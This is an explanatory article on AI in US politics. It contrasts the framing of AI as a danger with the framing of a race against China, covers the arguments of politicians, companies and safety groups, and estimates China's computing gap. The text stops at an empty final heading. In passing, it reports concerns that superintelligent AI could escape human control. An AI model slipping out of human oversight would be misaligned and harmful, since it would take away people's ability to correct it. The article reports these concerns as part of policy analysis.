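# AI as a political issue in the United States: the danger framing and the race with China

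## What are the two framings, and who uses them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a contested issue in American politics in 2025 and 2026. Politicians describe it in two main ways. Some present it as a threat to jobs, children, democracy, human dignity or, at the extreme, human survival. Others present it as a contest with China that the United States must win. Politicians in both parties use each description, and many use both.

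In 2025, Steve Bannon, who was President Donald Trump's chief White House strategist in 2017 and now hosts the podcast *War Room*, used the danger framing when he called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind". The White House used the race framing in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which said the United States and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race" against the Soviet Union.

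### The original wording

Most readers got Bannon's line second-hand. In late November 2025, ABC News covered resistance to AI within MAGA ("Make America Great Again", Trump's political movement) in an article and in the video *Inside MAGA's growing fight to stop Trump's AI revolution* (2025). Other outlets then repeated the line in two versions. AlterNet, in *Trump's former chief strategist now warns his agenda will 'crush the working class'*, printed the singular "technology". Raw Story, in *'Dangerous': Steve Bannon leads MAGA civil war on Trump's AI policy*, printed a whole sentence from *War Room*, in which Bannon complained that a person opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill, or having their hair braided, faces more restrictions than apply to "the most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind".

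Bannon also spoke to ABC directly and may have used both forms. The longer one is more informative because it shows that he was arguing about rules. Trump seemed ready to stop the states from regulating AI, and Bannon wanted to prevent that. He had already raised the alarm in April 2023, when, according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon*, he played his audience a *60 Minutes* segment on AI and told them that anyone not scared out of their wits by it was not a sentient being.

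The White House released the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the occasion was a Washington summit called "Winning the AI Race", which the *All-In* podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum put on together, and the main drafter was Dean Ball, then a White House technology adviser. The Hill attributed the introduction to several senior Trump officials. They wrote that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. They then compared this race to the space race. The government's web page for the *AI Action Plan* opens in nearly the same way, but it lists "economic and security" benefits and replaces the space-race comparison with a promise that the nation will win under Trump.

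These opening lines do not name the opponent, but Axios (2025) reported on the day of release that the plan was about beating China and speeding up AI development at home.

### Problem, cause and remedy

A framing is a way of describing an issue that selects the problem, its cause and the remedy. Bannon's statement uses the danger framing, which describes AI as a threat. The White House's statement uses the race framing, which describes AI as a contest with China that the United States must win.

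Bannon's immediate concern is that AI could "crush the working class", as AlterNet quoted him. He blames the owners of the technology companies, whom he calls "broligarchs", more than the machines. He says they are building technology that will replace their own workers, and that the government is helping them. On a November 2025 episode that Fortune (2025) quoted, he warned listeners that the companies want their productivity only until the robots arrive, "and then they'll toss you aside like trash".

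He has called for stricter measures over time. In late 2025 he was defending the states against preemption, in which federal action overrides or blocks state laws. In May 2026 he joined more than 60 other Trump allies in a letter to the president about frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. As Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026), the signers compared these models with nuclear technology and aviation, and asked for mandatory testing and government approval before any company deploys a potentially dangerous model.

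The White House (2025) sees the problem as the possibility that another country might lead in AI. It attributes this partly to the rival's own effort and partly to American regulation, writing that the private sector must be free of "bureaucratic red tape" if the country is to keep its lead. Its plan, which by its own count contains more than 90 federal actions, therefore aims to remove rules, build data centres and their power supply faster, and sell American AI abroad.

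People who emphasize AI's dangers see regulation as the remedy, while those who emphasize the race with China see it as one reason the United States could lose. This explains why the two sides clash so hard over policy even though they agree that AI is enormously powerful.

An elite cue is a signal by which a trusted leader tells followers what to think about an issue. "Elites" here means people with outsized political influence, including officeholders, candidates, media figures, company heads, donors and advocacy leaders. Salience is how much an issue matters to voters, as distinct from what they think about it. For example, a *War Room* listener may come to fear AI because of Bannon's cues but still vote based on electricity prices.

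### Who uses which framing

The race framing has its strongest support in the tech right, a group of investors, executives and officials allied with Trump who favour fast AI development and light rules. David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's "AI and crypto czar" in 2025, gave the standard version when the Action Plan came out. "We believe we're in an AI race," he said in AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025), and the administration wanted the United States to win it. Marc Andreessen, a former Democrat who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign, has also attacked the danger framing directly. In an essay on his firm's site, a16z, he wrote that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it", and described it as a computer program that people own and control like any other.

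The populist right, which distrusts large technology companies, opposes them within Trump's coalition. Bannon is its most outspoken figure on AI, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, is its most prominent officeholder. In a speech his office published in *ICYMI* (2025), Hawley told a conference of national conservatives that AI "threatens the common man". Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, argued that states must keep the right to regulate AI.

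The right is divided into more than two camps. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, a report for the conservative site The Daily Signal, sorted it into four groups: accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible; populists, who worry about jobs; a pro-family group concerned with children and human dignity; and a national security group worried about China. Tim Estes, the founder of a company that makes AI products for children's online safety, told Mitchell that everyone except the accelerationists adds up to more than 80 percent of Trump's base. He cited no poll for the figure, and he is not a neutral observer. Even a large share of the base would not guarantee access to the administration. Bannon himself conceded to Mitchell that the accelerationists are, on paper, by far the strongest coalition. A source close to the administration said in Axios'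 *AI scrambles the political map* that nobody in Humans First, the conservative group behind the May 2026 letter, had any influence in the White House.

Progressive Democrats mostly use the danger framing. The best-known politician to do so is Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats. Gambino reported in *'Slow this thing down'* that Sanders, appearing at Stanford University with the California congressman Ro Khanna, called for action to "slow this thing down" and spoke of the most dangerous moment in the country's modern history. Sanders, like Bannon, blames a handful of very rich men. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, also blames the administration, and said in Weigel (2025), *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that the AI industry "controls this White House".

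Centrist Democrats more often speak of the race. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware and Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced a resolution on keeping American "dominance" in AI. In a statement from his office, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), Coons said the country's prosperity and safety rest on its ability "to win the AI race". Democrats can use the phrase without supporting Trump's policies. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing in January 2026 that America must lead the race and that the administration was giving away the country's advantages by letting certain AI chips go to China. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes several cases in which lawmakers cite the race in support of quite different bills.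 Not all centrists keep to the race framing. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, ordered a one-year halt to new data centres in 2026, and a White House official accused Democrats of weakening America's edge over China.

AI companies are the hardest camp to place, because their leaders use both framings, sometimes for different audiences. According to The Fulcrum, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the winner between the United States and China will be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely. The industry also pays to promote the race framing in elections. Andreessen Horowitz and people connected with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, back the super PAC Leading the Future with about $100 million. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.) The group's spokesman,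 Josh Vlasto, conceded to Weigel that children, privacy and jobs need protecting, then asked who should control that process: "The United States or China?"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given critics some of their strongest material. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. *MAGA's AI juggling act* (Axios, 2025) describes how the warning spread through MAGA media, where Bannon discussed it on his show. Amodei went further in a September 2026 essay, promising to rein in development of the most advanced systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly endorsed the essay, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026).

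AI safety groups are organisations that mainly work to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The one that appears most often in this debate is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014. It organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly every mental task, until the public wants it and scientists have found a safe way to build it. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" differently, as a name for all AI. Reuters listed Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck among the signers, alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made current AI possible. In September 2026 the institute brought Sanders and Bannon together on a Washington stage, which AFP covered in *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026).

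The safety side also has campaign money. Marketing AI Institute's *The Politicization of AI* cites a *New York Times* report of a super PAC network that hoped to raise $50 million for candidates who favour safety rules. The network reportedly has ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, and many of the movement's members rank AI among the gravest risks. It also reportedly has ties to Anthropic insiders, so people from AI companies are involved in the spending on both sides.

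### Holding both framings at once

People often combine the danger framing and the race framing by giving the danger as the reason to race. The argument is that advanced AI will give whoever controls it the means to do great harm, that China is building it and would use it against the United States, and that the United States must therefore get there first. Coons reasoned this way when he warned that if China took the lead, it would strengthen its weapons and step up its cyberattacks on American industry.

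The argument depends on someone being in control of the AI. Sanders expects that an AI more intelligent than humans "will escape human control". If he is right, having Americans build it offers little protection, and building it faster makes matters worse for everyone, including Americans. People who agree that AI is dangerous can therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they fear the system or its owner.

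Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, separated these two fears in testimony to the House committee on competition with China. He said the United States is in two races with China (Beall, 2025). The first is for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage. Here, much like the Action Plan, he said America should "dominate" through construction, deployment and deregulation. The second is the race to superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time and its own creation, and which "cannot be won – only survived". For this race he proposed a narrow dialogue with Beijing and possibly a treaty, provided that each side could verify what the other was doing.

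Elissa Slotkin, a centrist Democratic senator from Michigan and former CIA analyst, combines the framings differently. In September 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Vision for America's National Security*, she called for winning the technology race "just like we won the nuclear and space races". The White House makes almost the same comparison, but Slotkin, who had just visited the Los Alamos laboratory, used nuclear history to argue for a larger government role. She wanted public research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and then rules like those the Atomic Energy Commission worked out for civilian nuclear power. One reason she gave was that AI can become smarter than the people designing it.

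On the right, Hawley has proposed banning trade in AI technology with China, arguing that beating China means limiting its use of American inventions. Bannon also objects to supplying the Chinese Communist Party with American AI. Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, spoke of an "existential race with Communist China" and promised in the same address to protect workers and safeguard children. His office summarised the address in *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership in Major Address*.

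Some speakers reject one framing outright. In September 2026, days after Amodei's essay, Trump dismissed fears for human survival as "a hoax" and cited the lead over China as a reason to refuse new federal rules. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was less absolute that week. He said Congress would "potentially" need to set guardrails, but that with a moratorium on development "we will lose the race". Sanders, who was about to propose a ban on superintelligent AI, used the racing image to argue for stopping. He said the companies' promises to slow down were not enough, because a driver heading for a cliff has to brake.

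## How does the race argument work, and where did it come from?

When Trump and Johnson pointed to China in September 2026 as a reason to go easy on rules for AI, they were using an argument that American officials, lawmakers and executives had built up over roughly a decade. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI gives decisive economic and military power to the country that leads in it.
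2. China is close behind the United States.
3. The first country to arrive keeps its advantage.
4. Rules slow the leader down.
5. So American rules on AI should be light.

Most speakers state one or two of these and leave the listener to supply the rest.

### Who relies on which premise

Sacks relied on the claim about decisive power in his statement on the Action Plan, where he said that the United States had to win the race to remain "the leading economic and military power". Trump made the same claim in September 2026, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

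In March 2025, while the White House was collecting advice for the Action Plan, OpenAI stressed how close China is, warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a critique of the race argument by a law professor at Peking University who is also affiliated with Yale, quotes the warning. People who stress China's closeness also like to say that America is ahead, and the two claims are in some tension. The White House summary of the plan calls the United States the global leader in data centre construction, computing hardware and models. Both claims can be true if the lead is small or easily lost, and analysts disagree about whether it is.

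People mean different things by "arrive". The Action Plan gives a mainly commercial account, in which the leader sets the world's standards. People who expect superintelligence soon give a more dramatic one, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems at some point do most AI research. Progress then depends on how good a country's AI already is, so the leader keeps pulling further ahead. The leader uses its better AI to develop new weapons, such as cyberattacks that could disable a rival's ability to retaliate, and becomes strong enough to shut down every other AI programme by threat or force.

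Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, and Amodei on turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage. They point out that the doctrine assumes the winner can control what it has built. One of the co-authors, Andrea Miotti, runs ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence.

Trump, Vice President JD Vance and Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, mainly argue that rules slow the country in the lead. In July 2025, Trump said that too much regulation of AI would kill "the source of American genius and technological power", Fox News (2025) reported.

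Even if all four premises are true, they do not justify light rules unless the speaker also believes that the speed gained is worth more than the harm the rules would have prevented. Abiri, who calls the whole argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", says its users treat every month of extra speed as more important to national security than any risk that oversight could remove. Politicians rarely defend that trade-off openly. Trump came close to doing so in Ireland when he suggested that winning the race would itself help to deal with the dangers.

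### Other conclusions from the same premises

A government can also improve its position in the race by slowing its rival. This is the argument for export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools. After Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told PolitiFact that Washington has no way to hold China back other than export controls. McGuire's argument depends on the claims about power, closeness and lasting advantage, but not on the claim that rules are a handicap, since it supports a strict rule on an American company.

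People who think the advantage comes from wide adoption want instead to export as much as possible. The Action Plan tries to combine exports to allies with tighter enforcement of chip controls against adversaries. Janet Egan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, commented in its *Noteworthy* (2025) that the Biden administration had relied heavily on restriction, while Trump's plan centres on spreading American technology.

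The premises can also justify public spending. Slotkin used them to call for research on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Parts of the Action Plan do too, including support for a national computing resource for universities and start-ups. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) noted that many of the plan's measures match the 89 recommendations in an earlier report linked to Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. The overlap covers computing for researchers, AI education in schools and better testing of AI systems.

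### From AlphaGo to DeepSeek

The first shock in this history was to China. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China more than two thousand years ago. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, argued in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that AlphaGo had been China's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 startled Americans into a crash space programme of their own.

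On 1 September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". This was a plain statement of the claim about decisive power, though Russia was not a leading contender. Putin added that he would not want anyone to hold a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned.

American companies soon began using the rivalry with China in arguments about domestic policy. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, brought notes to a Senate hearing on privacy. According to Abiri, they described American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. This argument was aimed at antitrust law, more than four years before the public release of ChatGPT.

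The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018 and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, proposed a full programme of policies for competing with China. Its final report, in March 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. The commission mainly recommended federal funding and controls on technology. It wanted Congress to double spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion, and the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

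After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, Congress began to discuss rules for AI, and companies used the race argument to oppose them. A technology trade group told a Senate hearing in 2023 that excessive regulation would give an advantage to "authoritarian nations". Amodei warned Congress that July of grave threats to national security within two to three years, but argued that a pause would only give power to adversaries.

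In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as AI as good as or better than humans across all mental tasks. This was the first recommendation in its annual report. Here too, the commission used the race with China to argue for a large government role.

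On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests and was free to download. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", applying to the United States the comparison Lee had made about China.

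DeepSeek made it much easier to believe that China is close behind. It also weakened the claim that whoever arrives first keeps the advantage, since a follower had closed most of the gap within months, but politicians mostly focused on how close China was.

### Vance, Cruz and the Action Plan

Three days after R1 came out, Trump signed an order calling for a plan to sustain America's "global AI dominance". He had already revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Vance explained the new approach to foreign governments on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he opened by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the theme of an earlier summit in the series. He said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He argued that the future would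 be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

Vance accused "authoritarian regimes" of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda, and promised to block their access to the technology. He combined this with a call for light rules at home. The United States then did not join the more than 60 nations that signed a joint statement, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

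Cruz brought the argument to Congress in May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". When he announced the hearing, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Later that month the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed the moratorium.

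The Action Plan followed on 23 July. Michigan Public summarized its main point in the title *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025). In the innovation section, the White House told federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations for theories of liability that burden AI. It also told agencies that award AI-related funding to consider each state's AI laws and to limit funding where those laws might interfere.

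Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw this last measure as an attempt to use funding to achieve what Congress had just refused to enact. But the White House also wrote that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

The plan itself set out nonbinding goals, as the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025) noted, but Trump signed three executive orders the same day:

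- **Permits.** The first order speeds up federal approval of data centres. According to Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025), it also revokes a Biden order from that January whose own title promised to advance American leadership in AI.
- **Exports.** The second gives the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for selling complete packages of American AI technology abroad. Its text, in the Federal Register (2025), names the aim of making other countries less dependent on AI "developed by our adversaries".
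- **"Woke AI".** The third concerns ideological bias in the AI that the federal government uses.

The first two orders follow from the race argument, but the third has little to do with it, because the argument's premises about China don't require the government to buy politically neutral chatbots. PBS attributed that order to the culture-war preoccupations of the venture capitalists who had endorsed Trump.

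The plan is also less hostile to safety work than Vance's speech. The White House list of actions includes research on control and interpretability (working out what happens inside AI models), a system for evaluating models, and investment in protection against biological threats. The administration evidently thought some precautions would barely slow AI development, or would even help it.

At the launch, Trump said that "America is the country that started the AI race" and promised that America would win it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. He also accused Biden of having wanted to lose.

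By September 2026 Trump was using the argument against critics as well as rules. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen", though he allowed that "we can put guardrails". *Trump: 'Sick Conspiracy' Against AI and Data Centers Only Helps China* (Weiss, 2026), written for the conservative site RedState, reported his charge of a conspiracy. Two weeks later, Fox News's *China 'respects' Trump's decision to refer to artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* (Hagstrom, 2026) still summarised his position as being that opposition to data centres "only benefits Beijing". This goes further than Cruz, who argued that rules would slow American companies. Opponents can answer that claim with evidence, but if they are accused of helping China, they have to defend their loyalty first.

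### Space race or arms race?

The space race had a finish line, and anyone could tell when it was crossed. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the decade was out, and the United States did it in July 1969. The prize was mainly prestige, and the landing put the Soviet Union in no greater danger.

The AI race has no agreed finish line, unlike the race to the Moon. In the Carnegie Endowment podcast episode *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, Chivvis and Kahl (2025) ask what beating China would mean. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said on Interesting Times with Ross Douthat (*China's Not the Problem. We Are*, 2026) that it is hard to call the contest a race because the two countries want different things from AI. The writer Sebastian Mallaby suggested on a CFR podcast that the result may depend less on who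 builds the smartest model first than on who puts AI to work across the economy. If he is right, the contest looks more like the spread of electricity, and neither country would win it on a particular day.

The space race is also an odd model for deregulation, because a federal agency ran the Moon programme. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at more than 4 percent in 1966.

Others prefer a military comparison. Gary Palmer, a Republican congressman from Alabama, told a House hearing in 2025 that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". An arms race has no finish, because each side's new weapons give the other a reason to build more. It has no safe winner either. During the Cold War, each superpower kept enough missiles to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so having more missiles added little security. Strategists called this mutually assured destruction,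 the phrase Abiri's title alludes to. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually negotiated limits on their arsenals, an option that comparisons to the race to the Moon tend to obscure.

Believers in the dominance doctrine think AI would break that stalemate. They expect the leader to overwhelm even a nuclear-armed rival, which would end the arms race. But the period just before that would be very dangerous, because a government that expects to lose everything has a reason to strike while it still can. Aschenbrenner himself worried about "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western AI. Once American victory was clear, he wanted the United States to offer China a share of the benefits in return for limits on the technology. The Manhattan Project offers only modest support for the idea of a permanent lead, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after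 the first American one.

Trump's language does not always fit either comparison. In May 2026, two weeks before he was due to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he called the contest "very friendly competition", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs* (2026).

### Democrats and companies

Biden said in his farewell address on 15 January 2025 that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. In the speech, he also warned that AI could create new threats "unless safeguards are in place". Maria Cantwell of Washington State, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, told the May 2025 hearing that "we want to win against China". Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, had warned in 2023 that Beijing might overtake the United States and write the rules for AI.

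These Democrats share the Republicans' view of what is at stake but disagree with them about whether rules slow the country in the lead. Abiri describes a debate in Congress in which Republicans warn against overreach and Democrats answer that well-designed guardrails can help the United States lead. A Democrat who talks about beating China has therefore not conceded the case for deregulation, although Abiri thinks the shared language makes strict rules harder to pass, whoever uses it.

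Company leaders tend to accept regulation in principle and then add a condition. Altman asked the same hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In submissions to the White House in March 2025, companies used the rivalry with China to argue both for fewer rules and for more government testing. OpenAI argued that state rules could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and industry. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic supported the goal of American dominance and warned that without enough energy its developers might have to move overseas, but it also wanted the government to be able to assess powerful AI systems quickly.

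### Does the argument serve its users?

Abiri thinks the argument persists because it is useful to the people who make it. He writes that companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. PBS found "familiar tech lobby pitches" in the Action Plan, such as faster sales abroad and easier construction of data centres, and noted that Sacks is one of four investors who host the podcast behind the launch event. Companies and trade groups welcomed the plan. In reactions collected by The American Presidency Project, Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, praised its "clear" mission to win the race by "removing roadblocks".

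Abiri spends most of his article on the content of the race argument, which could be sound whatever the motives behind it. He claims that deregulation fails even as a way to beat China. He argues that a lead does not last because AI spreads quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He also argues that good rules can speed innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that weak rules directly harm security. In his account, weak rules first make disinformation and cyberattacks easier, later put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and finally push countries to deploy AI they cannot control. If every government deregulates to win the race, all of them end up less safe, which is what he means by "mutually assured deregulation". He sees a milder form of the same reasoning in Beijing, which dropped a blanket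 licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

The case against a lasting lead is the best supported of these arguments, though it would not convince believers in the dominance doctrine, who expect the pattern to change once AI can do AI research. The claim that rules help innovation is weaker. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, and those findings may not apply well to frontier models.

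Defenders of the race argument answer the charge of self-interest by arguing that safety rules protect the largest companies. In Paris, Vance said that those demanding the strictest rules were "very often the people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market". He argued that small companies, unlike large ones, cannot afford lawyers, and cited the cost to smaller firms of complying with Europe's privacy law. On this view, light rules protect start-ups and graduate students. The race argument can also go against the industry's interests, as when experts use it to oppose Nvidia's sales to China.

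Vance's suspicion is reasonable for any company that lobbies for rules its competitors would struggle to meet, but it doesn't match what the biggest companies asked for at the time. A month after he spoke, Google urged Washington to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in place of what it called a "patchwork" of regulation.

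## Is the United States in a race with China?

Companies and politicians may profit from talk of a race with China, but the race could still be real. People who say there is one may mean any of these things:

- The United States and China are competing over AI, commercially and militarily.
- China is close behind.
- China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

Evidence from 2026 leaves little doubt that the United States and China are competing in AI. China is close behind in model quality but far behind in computing power. Its government has given little public sign of trying to reach superintelligence first.

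### Commercial and military competition

In November 2026 two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical values the model learned in training, so anyone can download it, adapt it and run it on their own computers. The chairs announced their findings in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

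Airbnb told the investigators that it runs adapted versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It thought replacing one of them, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months. According to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the chairs' other example was Anysphere, which owns the coding platform Cursor.

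The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed the trend to cost, customisation and "near-frontier performance", and found that no American open-weight model could compete at the price and performance the market wants. The chairs compared the Chinese models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small rural carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

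The comparison only partly holds. Airbnb runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, which the committees said substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep using it even if the developer stops publishing new ones. The chairs' stronger worry is that a Chinese model might behave differently in ways ordinary tests miss.

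They also wrote that Beijing was deliberately spreading open-weight models to make other countries dependent, and that the money-making phase had begun. But Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. In August, Chinese industry experts had told the state-run Global Times that the inquiry was politically driven and reflected American fear of losing technological supremacy (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026).

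The military side of the race is harder for outsiders to assess. The House chairs added an annex on the AI developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and a second, classified annex. The US Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Two of the department's contractors, Palantir and Scale AI, had pushed for the increase, citing China.

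### How close is China?

By late 2026 the world's best open-weight models were Chinese, and they trailed the best American models by some months. That is close enough for an airline or a shop choosing a chatbot, which may care more about price. It is harder to say how much of the progress is China's own. The House chairs found that much of it rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A developer can extract capabilities by training its own model on a stronger model's answers. If the chairs are right, Chinese companies can follow closely but may find it harder to pull ahead, because they would no longer have a stronger model to copy.

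China is much further behind in computing power. Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips, runs one of its largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

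They used satellite images to identify the type, size and number of the cooling units, then estimated how much heat the buildings could shed and so how much power the computers inside could draw. The estimate came to 286 megawatts across four buildings, three of which showed signs of operating, such as moving fans. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer that those three buildings probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the weaker 910B.

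A 910C does roughly 76% of the work of an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Horinger therefore has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Even at the top of that range, it would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Horinger seems to be among the largest sites in China. Cottier and Bye looked for larger ones and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed it. They also estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At the same conversion rate, those chips together would be equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, well short of Colossus 2 alone. This total excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies also use.

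China is building computing capacity quickly. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at a site there. *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), from the state-run People's Daily Online, reports that the region's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years. But Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

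One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine between those years. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

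American policy on chip exports could narrow the gap sooner than Huawei could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

How much this matters depends on which contest is meant. A company can win customers with a cheap model that is slightly behind the best. The dominance doctrine depends instead on AI doing most AI research, which would need vast numbers of chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated that training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 25,000 chips and cited expert estimates that training could take millions by 2030. Horinger could handle training on the 2023 scale but not on the 2030 scale. China is therefore furthest behind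 in the contest that concerns the people most worried about a decisive lead.

eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) described technology leaders in China as tempering expectations that the country would overtake the United States.

### What does Beijing want?

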